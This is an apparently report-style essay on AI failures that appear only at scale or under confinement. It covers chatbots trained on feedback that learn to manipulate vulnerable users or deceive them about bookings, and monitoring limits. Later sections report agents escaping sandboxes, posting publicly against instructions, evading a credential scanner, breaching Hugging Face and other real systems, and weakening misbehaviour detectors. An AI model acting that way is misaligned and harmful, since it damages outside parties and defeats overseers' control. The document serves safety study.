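A fault that affects only a few people may not show up in an average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with small models of the time and simulated users. In one set-up, users told a chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some, called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their messages and encourage the behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

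An A/B test would not have revealed the harmful replies, because the 2% of users who received them gave the chatbot good ratings, so satisfaction would have gone up. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the harmful replies appeared only with users of a particular kind.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the problem, with mixed results. They first added safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed. The chatbot stopped claiming that it had made the booking, as it had learned to do without the filter, and instead learned to talk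 users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a missing ticket, but they might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of going.

These results show what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. The users were language models. The descriptions of the gameable users hinted that they were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real people, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify.

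Later work has made some progress in detecting such faults. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several periods instead of a single reaction. If a change raises immediate approval but makes people less likely to return, for instance, a developer can see the conflict and adjust the reward. This should help with faults like "Sending Love". It may not help the gullible 2%, who might return more often because the chatbot encourages them. To find these users, a developer would have to look at groups of users separately and judge their conversations by something other than their reactions.

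### Feedback from strangers and from colleagues

Users can also train a system badly on purpose. Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data that a model learns from, and anyone can do it through a public feedback button. Sparse feedback makes this easier because a campaign only has to outnumber the few users who react. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart. At that rate, 10,000 messages on a political topic would get about ten hearts, and a campaign with 20 accounts could triple that number. Han and colleagues also raised the share of hearted messages in their training data to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from, which would amplify planted hearts as well as genuine ones.

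Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had been talking to people in China since 2014 and had, by the company's count, some 40 million users when Microsoft launched Tay, a similar chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day users had got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, wrote afterwards that the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the kind that a coordinated group then used. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat a phrase, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from learning. XiaoIce's good record was still a poor guide to how Tay would behave, because XiaoIce had different users on platforms with different rules.

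A confined system has fewer of these problems. Most staff have little reason to sabotage a tool they depend on, and the developer can ask a user what a thumbs-down meant. GPT-4o's expert testers could describe their unease in words, which they couldn't have done with a click. Meta relies on known raters for a similar reason. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained raters' preferences. Users' reactions had only a supporting role because they stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and the paper describes how to use them effectively in RL as an open question.

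A confined group produces little data. Jackson and colleagues say that real-time RL is noisy and needs large batches before it makes progress, and one office may never produce enough. The data will also reflect the particular people in that office. If Anthropic had trained its AI shopkeeper on ratings from the staff who shopped there, they would presumably have rewarded discounts and free items, and the shop would have lost money even faster.

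Training can fit user data too closely even when it draws on a large public, as happened with Meta's twelfth model. A reward model, which scores answers as raters would, rated the new version above the old one in 70.7% of comparisons on messages from users, above the usual range of 50 to 65%, but in only 43.7% on messages from internal testers. In a live test, engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited the reward model's weaknesses on the kind of user messages it had learned from. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning and aim to keep the win rate below 65%. Other developers could easily copy this check, but both figures come from reward models, so problems that those models miss may not show up in either.

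A close fit to one setting can be an advantage as long as the product stays in that setting. Cassano says that Cursor cares about software engineering "inside Cursor only", and that training has made Composer so familiar with the editor's tools that it should work without written instructions. Cursor is also exploring versions for individual organisations. If a bank trained one on its own engineers' reactions, the agent might learn to avoid outside software libraries and leave old code alone. A start-up that later bought the same agent could find it unusually cautious, and the developer could not give the start-up a list of the bank's habits, because they are spread through the model's parameters. Starting each new customer from a common base version is safer than starting from another customer's version.

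### Which version did anyone examine?

Updating also makes a system harder to oversee. Mass General Brigham's silent trial of its sepsis model took almost six months. If Cursor released a new version of Composer every five hours, a version studied for that long could be more than 800 versions out of date by the end. The findings might still apply to the latest version, but someone would have to show that they did.

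A developer should compare each new version both with the one before it and with a fixed earlier version that someone has examined thoroughly, because small declines can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the score on a safety test by no more than 0.1 percentage points, because smaller changes are hard to tell from noise. A hundred such updates could lower the score by 10 percentage points even if each one passes the check.

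Medical regulators faced this problem early. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A significant change normally requires a new application. Under a 2022 law, manufacturers can describe certain future changes in a predetermined change control plan and ask the FDA to approve them together with the device.

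According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a plan should have three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users, and sets the scores a new version must reach. The third assesses the risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. If it departs from the plan, it will probably need a new application, and selling the altered device without one can be illegal.

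One manufacturer used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The manufacturer tested it on a locked set of cases, with no patient in both the training and test data, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular patient groups.

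The European Union has a similar rule for high-risk systems in its AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the law's requirements) after any "substantial modification". Changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, so a provider can't yet be sure what a plan has to contain.

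Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. Outsiders can't always see what a plan allows, because only 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for.

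A manufacturer's predetermined change control plan can, in principle, allow automatic updates. The FDA says it will consider them and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. A plan may also let a device adapt differently at different hospitals. But the changes must be few, specific, testable and within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit unrestricted autonomous learning or model replacement. Once a manufacturer has more data on a group of patients within the approved population, it could use a plan to improve the tool for that group. If the FDA approved the tool for adults only, the manufacturer could not normally use the plan to extend it to children. Plans therefore handle changes to the system much better than changes to who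 uses it and for what.

Plans that set the terms for updates in advance would be harder to write for a model like Composer or GPT-4o than for a medical device like Fibresolve. Fibresolve's manufacturer could define success as a certain sensitivity and specificity, whereas Cursor knew which reactions it was rewarding in Composer but did not foresee that the reward would favour broken tool calls. Regulators also have little experience to draw on, as the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. A developer could still agree in advance on a procedure: which signals it will use, which tests a version must pass, how far the model may move from a version that outsiders have examined, and when to go back to that version. The value of the procedure would depend on its tests. One based on OpenAI's launch tests of April 2025 would have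 approved the GPT-4o update, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

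## What appears only when a system is used on a large scale?

A small trial can miss problems that depend on the amount of use, even if a developer tests a fixed version of the system on the right kinds of cases and users and sees no failures. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a small trial. Others arise only when many copies of a system run at the same time or compete with one another. Oversight also becomes harder, because the people who could check every output of a small deployment can't keep up with a large one.

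### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single use fails, and suppose that each use fails independently of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. A clean trial is compatible with many values of p, so the useful question is how large p could be before a clean trial would be surprising. By the usual 95% standard, the limit is the value at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

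(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service that will be used a million times a day. The last column shows how long the trial would take in an office that makes 200 requests a day.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Time the office needs |
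|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 50 days |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 500 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 41 years |

One failure during the trial raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the developer would need 4.7 million uses to reach the bound in the last row.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. They also apply it to subgroups, where the bound can be much higher. If only 300 of 10,000 failure-free uses came from teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 1 in 100. Regulatory guidance favours the rule for side effects first found after a drug goes on sale, which can make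 them look more common than they are.

For AI systems, the rule is more likely to be too generous. Ten thousand requests from 50 employees who keep asking for the same few things provide less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. A failure is also counted only if someone notices it. If nobody checks the summaries an assistant writes, a trial full of bad summaries will appear to have no failures.

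### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Few developers can collect three million carefully checked uses before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. One is to replay past conversations with a new model and use the results to forecast how it will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with ten million messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 50 times a day.

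Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that had not occurred in testing. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, because a single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A model may refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas a hundred times in a row and still have a small chance of complying on the next attempt. Researchers can estimate this chance by repeating the query. If the behaviour is the output of one specific sentence, they can instead calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

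The forecast relies on a pattern among the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance and the most dangerous in 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably not see the behaviour, but could expect it at 100,000.

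Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes linear, fit a straight line to the ten highest-scoring test queries, and extend it. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse for safety because they falsely reassure developers.

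A risk that looks small in any single query can become large over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption can fail because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because confirming a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries.

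A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), applied the forecast to prompts from real users that were labeled "toxic" and measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. The paper traces such errors to two assumptions, that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of request makes up one in a million messages, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and a line fitted to the other requests carries no information about it.

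Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that its behavior on the test set predicts its behavior on the deployment set. In a game where the model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against the risk directly. The idea is promising, but nobody has shown that it works on a commercial product with millions of users.

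Other researchers look for ways to measure very small probabilities with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once in its most predictable setting. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Llama had looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on the single attempt, but was the less safe of the two with enough attempts.

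Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the change. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The estimates also proved fragile, because innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

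In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior from the model's answers alone. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, vary them, and repeat. If, at each of four stages, one prompt in ten passes, the estimated probability is one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the problem up in a similar way for outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Eshra and colleagues got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but only for answers that ran far too long or repeated themselves. They caution that because their prompts are artificial, the figures can be used to compare models but do not show how often users will encounter the problem.

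These methods are more informative than a count of zero failures, and a developer should use them before a large release. But they mostly project the same kind of use to larger numbers, and a wide release also changes the users and their requests. A developer who forecasts public use from office data should expect the forecast to be too low.

### When rivals use the same kind of software

Some effects arise between systems, so they can't be measured as a failure rate for a single system. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins, the gap between price and cost, changed after they adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations,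 margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an earlier summary of the work by two of the researchers, reports that adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted it than when none had.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. If at least two of these four patterns changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017. Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that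 also affected their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would.

Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, so better demand prediction alone probably does not explain the higher margins. The pricing data suggest that the software discouraged price cuts. Where all the stations had adopted it, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until the others respond. If they respond at once, the cut gains almost nothing, so prices stay high without any agreement between the stations.

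A trial of the software at one of two rival stations would have found no increase in margins and no harm to drivers. Drivers were harmed only when the second station adopted it too, and even then each copy was working as intended by raising its owner's profit.

It is unclear how much depends on rivals using the same software, because Clark and Ershov could not observe which product each station had bought. They point out that if one supplier served several rivals, its software could use data from all of them to coordinate their prices. In simulated markets, learning algorithms can settle on high prices and punish any competitor that undercuts them, but some combinations of algorithms increase competition. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it. Such tests also make sense for any agent that will buy, sell or negotiate, since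 a trial with human customers can't show how it behaves towards other agents. The results will depend on which rivals the testers simulate.

### Shared failure

Copies of a system can also fail together without ever interacting. Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of a certain kind of tumour. If their errors are independent, a second opinion reduces the share that both miss to 1%. If both simply follow the same AI tool, and it misses 10%, they miss the same tumours and the second opinion adds nothing. Any organisation that relies on an independent check, as a bank relies on its auditor, can lose it in this way even if neither party changes its procedures. A trial at one hospital would measure the 10% correctly but would not show that the neighbouring hospital now misses the same patients.

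Shared components can have this effect even when the products look different. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical mental-health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside firm's classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model responds as if to a crisis. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report, even though each component may have passed its own tests. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should also test the components together, which is difficult because each company usually sees only the part it runs. They support this with reasoning rather than measurements. If a hundred employers buy the same classifier and it labels too many cases as crises, the errors will affect staff at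 all of them, and each employer may think the problem is local.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's robotaxis reached the dark signals, switched on their hazard lights and stopped, sometimes in the middle of the intersection, so other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service.

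According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and responses were delayed. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

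To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and 20 staff each answer one request a minute. About seven requests arrive each minute and the staff can handle 20, so a car rarely waits. If every car reaches a traffic signal that has lost power at about the same time, 800 requests arrive together and the staff need 40 minutes to answer them all. Many of the cars will block a road while they wait.

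This weakness is easier to overlook as a fleet grows. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests are spread more evenly over time in a large fleet than in a small one, so the company can employ fewer people per car and still answer quickly on a normal day. But when one event affects every car, the requests arrive together and the company has too few people to answer them quickly.

The failure rate per crossing would also look good for the day of the power cut, with 7,000 successful crossings and a limited number of stalled cars. The problem was the number of requests that arrived at once, which no test of a single car at a single dark signal would have revealed. Lost connections may have made it worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could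 leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

The incident led to calls for stricter regulation. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicles, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. His demand is reasonable, because a company can simulate a thousand simultaneous requests, or cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed course, without waiting for a disaster. Such tests would be most useful before a fleet grows, because a larger fleet needs more staff in an emergency.

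### How much can people review?

On ordinary days, people also review a smaller share of interactions when a system is widely used. Andon Labs could check almost every customer interaction by hand when it had seven vending machines. If a larger company has ten reviewers who each read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the reviewers will see a harmful one about every 50 days on average.

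| Conversations a day | Share that a person reads | Harmful conversations a day | Harmful conversations that a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 a day |
| 100,000 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 a day |
| 10 million | 0.02% | 100 | 0.02 a day |

If the reviewers choose conversations at random, they find one harmful case every 50 days, whatever the size of the service. In the smallest deployment, they catch every case this way. In the largest, they miss about 5,000 cases for each one they find, yet their reports look just as reassuring. The company would need 50,000 reviewers to read every conversation.

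Companies therefore use software to scan every conversation and pass suspicious ones to people. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a service with ten million conversations a day, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The ten reviewers can read a fifth of the flagged conversations and will find about 18 harmful cases a day, roughly 900 times as many as before. Fifty reviewers could read them all. Large services need this kind of monitoring, and its cost is modest.

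But the 10% that the monitor misses are probably concentrated in particular kinds of harm. A monitor usually does well on the kinds its makers had in mind and badly on the rest, so it may miss every case of a new kind. It may also share the blind spots of the system it watches, as the AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop did. OpenAI notes that its detection of some behaviours depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and could fail if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. People reading whole conversations can notice that something is odd without having a category for it, as some testers of GPT-4o did.

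A company can keep part of this ability by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag. If the ten reviewers spent a full day reading 2,000 of these and found nothing harmful, then by the rule of three the monitor could still be missing up to 15,000 harmful conversations a day. After a month of reading with no harmful conversations found, that bound would fall to 500 a day. Random reading can therefore reveal that a monitor is missing something common, but it can't show that the monitor catches rare harms. To test for those, the company has to plant known examples and see whether the monitor finds them.

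### Scale also reveals and repairs faults

Large-scale use makes rare failures inevitable, but it also makes them easier to notice. A fault that a small office would see once in a century may appear every day in a large public service, and engineers soon have enough examples to work out the cause.

Data from a large service can also improve tests of the next version. In the conversations it studied, OpenAI found one new kind of misbehaviour, which it calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI concluded that an automated search through simulated conversations would have found this before release. The main advantage of such a search over tests that people design is that nobody has to think of the behaviour first and write a test for it.

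Outsiders can share some of this benefit by using public collections of chats. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) shows that these can also produce informative forecasts. With 100,000 conversations from one collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A confined deployment can also supply useful data. OpenAI used 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees to simulate how such sessions would go with its next model, though these could not show what the public would ask of it.

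A developer that runs every copy of a system can repair them all at once. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that after the power cut, Waymo announced a software update to give its whole fleet more information about regional outages. When one human driver learns to handle a dark traffic signal, other drivers don't gain that skill. But an update can also spread a new fault to every copy, as the CrowdStrike update did, so a developer has good reason to send even an urgent repair to a few machines first.

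Learning from large-scale use works best when each failure is small and someone notices it quickly. A robotaxi company can learn from a stalled car, for example. Large-scale use is a poor way to learn about failures that are unacceptable even once, such as a model giving a capable group the missing step towards a biological weapon. For these, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries while the system is in use, meaning the highest chance that any one query produces the harmful answer. If the monthly maximum rose from one in a million in January to one in a thousand in March, the developer would have a warning and could restrict access before the first harmful answer.

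## Does keeping a system confined make it safe?

Keeping a system away from the public is the obvious precaution when even one failure would be unacceptable. The argument for this has four premises: a confined system has few users, it handles known inputs, people supervise it closely, and its operator can withdraw it easily. If these are true, failures should be rare and small. The premises hold fairly well for many narrow products at a single site. For highly capable general models, however, researchers had challenged the argument by spring 2025, and the incidents of 2026 gave reasons to doubt every premise.

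### Danger before release

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it criticised the habit of concentrating safety tests just before a public launch. That habit makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

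An outsider could still steal a confined model. A company can stop misuse of a public service by closing the service, but the model's stored parameters are worth stealing even when nobody is using it. An employee could also misuse the model, perhaps before anyone had tested it. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, by sabotaging research or copying its parameters to outside computers.

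METR therefore wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely in-house, forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure model parameters, and monitor how staff use the models. It also wants companies to publish how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers, since the public bears part of the risk without knowing about it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a related argument that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Apollo expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and it worries most about two outcomes. A company might use a system with unintended goals to develop its successors and lose control of the process, or a small group might gain great power from systems that outsiders don't know exist. Apollo found that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent,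 though some later laws address it.

METR concedes in its footnotes that tests before release prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers. It also concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, so a company that discloses more may make its model easier to steal.

Another objection is that much of this was hypothetical in early 2025. The evidence since then is uneven. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that malware compromised two OpenAI employees' devices in 2026 and attackers took a limited number of credentials. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files and the source code of its coding agent. These lapses did not involve model parameters, but they make parameter theft easier to imagine. None of the incidents below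 involved an employee deliberately misusing a model. By contrast, there is much more evidence that models can cause harm through their own actions.

OpenAI raises a different objection, that limited internal use makes models safer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer needs to watch a model at work before giving it to more people. METR could accept most of this, because it asks for tests before *widespread* internal use. The two disagree less about whether to use a model internally than about what protections must be in place first.

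### Three failures of containment

OpenAI gives the example of a general-purpose model built to work for long periods without supervision. In one internal test, the model tried to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. In another task, it evaded a scanner meant to stop it from using a credential.

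OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly and paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

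On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published this reassuring account, its investigators linked a far more serious intrusion to the company's own agents.

Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also entered an application on another cloud service and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

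The attack on Hugging Face ran mainly from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. The signs began much earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left the first message for other agents. An OpenAI team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what these signs meant.

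OpenAI has since quarantined the main model's parameters, paused some training and strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials taken from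 a security company to go further into that company's systems. In the last, a model broke into a company's online application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest intrusion, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected.

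Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it began the review. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company later moved 150 product engineers to security work and set new rules for outside testers. On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account seems more complete, since one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Correcting the network settings would have prevented these intrusions but would not have changed how the model responded to a real target.

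These cases complicate METR's advice to test for dangerous abilities earlier, because the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions happened during such tests. The tests are still worth running, but the test site needs security designed for a model that may be dangerous.

### The four premises after 2026

The number of human users is a poor measure of how much an agent system does. Almost no one was using the models that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500. A small trial would probably miss behaviour that rare, but a large programme of automated tests will produce it even with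 no customers.

Limiting a system to a few users is still good protection against hostile users, but it doesn't protect against a system that causes harm unprompted.

*Known inputs.* ExploitGym contained 898 fixed tasks, so OpenAI knew every task in advance. None of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Earlier models tended to give up when blocked, but the new one kept looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI therefore could not tell from the tasks alone what a more persistent model would do with any that were impossible. The agents also received inputs that OpenAI had not written, including requests and instructions from one another.

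The premise of *close supervision* held up worst. Both companies had switched off safeguards that protect their public products to measure the models' full abilities, so in this respect the confined models had less supervision than the ones on sale. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests, and it estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

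Better monitoring should help, but a capable agent may interfere with the monitoring too. According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents doing internal coding work had weakened a system meant to detect misbehavior. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

*Easy withdrawal* depends on someone knowing there is a reason to withdraw the system and understanding what went wrong. In early July OpenAI's security team repaired the affected service and, as a side effect, erased the agents' messages. It then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Switching off a model also can't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That leak was harmless,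 but a leaked password or piece of malware would be just as hard to take back.

These tests are an extreme form of confined use, because the companies gave their models hacking tasks and ran them with reduced safeguards. A language model that drafts letters inside a bank is much less likely to break into anything. Confinement helped once the companies understood the problem, because they could stop every copy at once.

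### Disclosures since October

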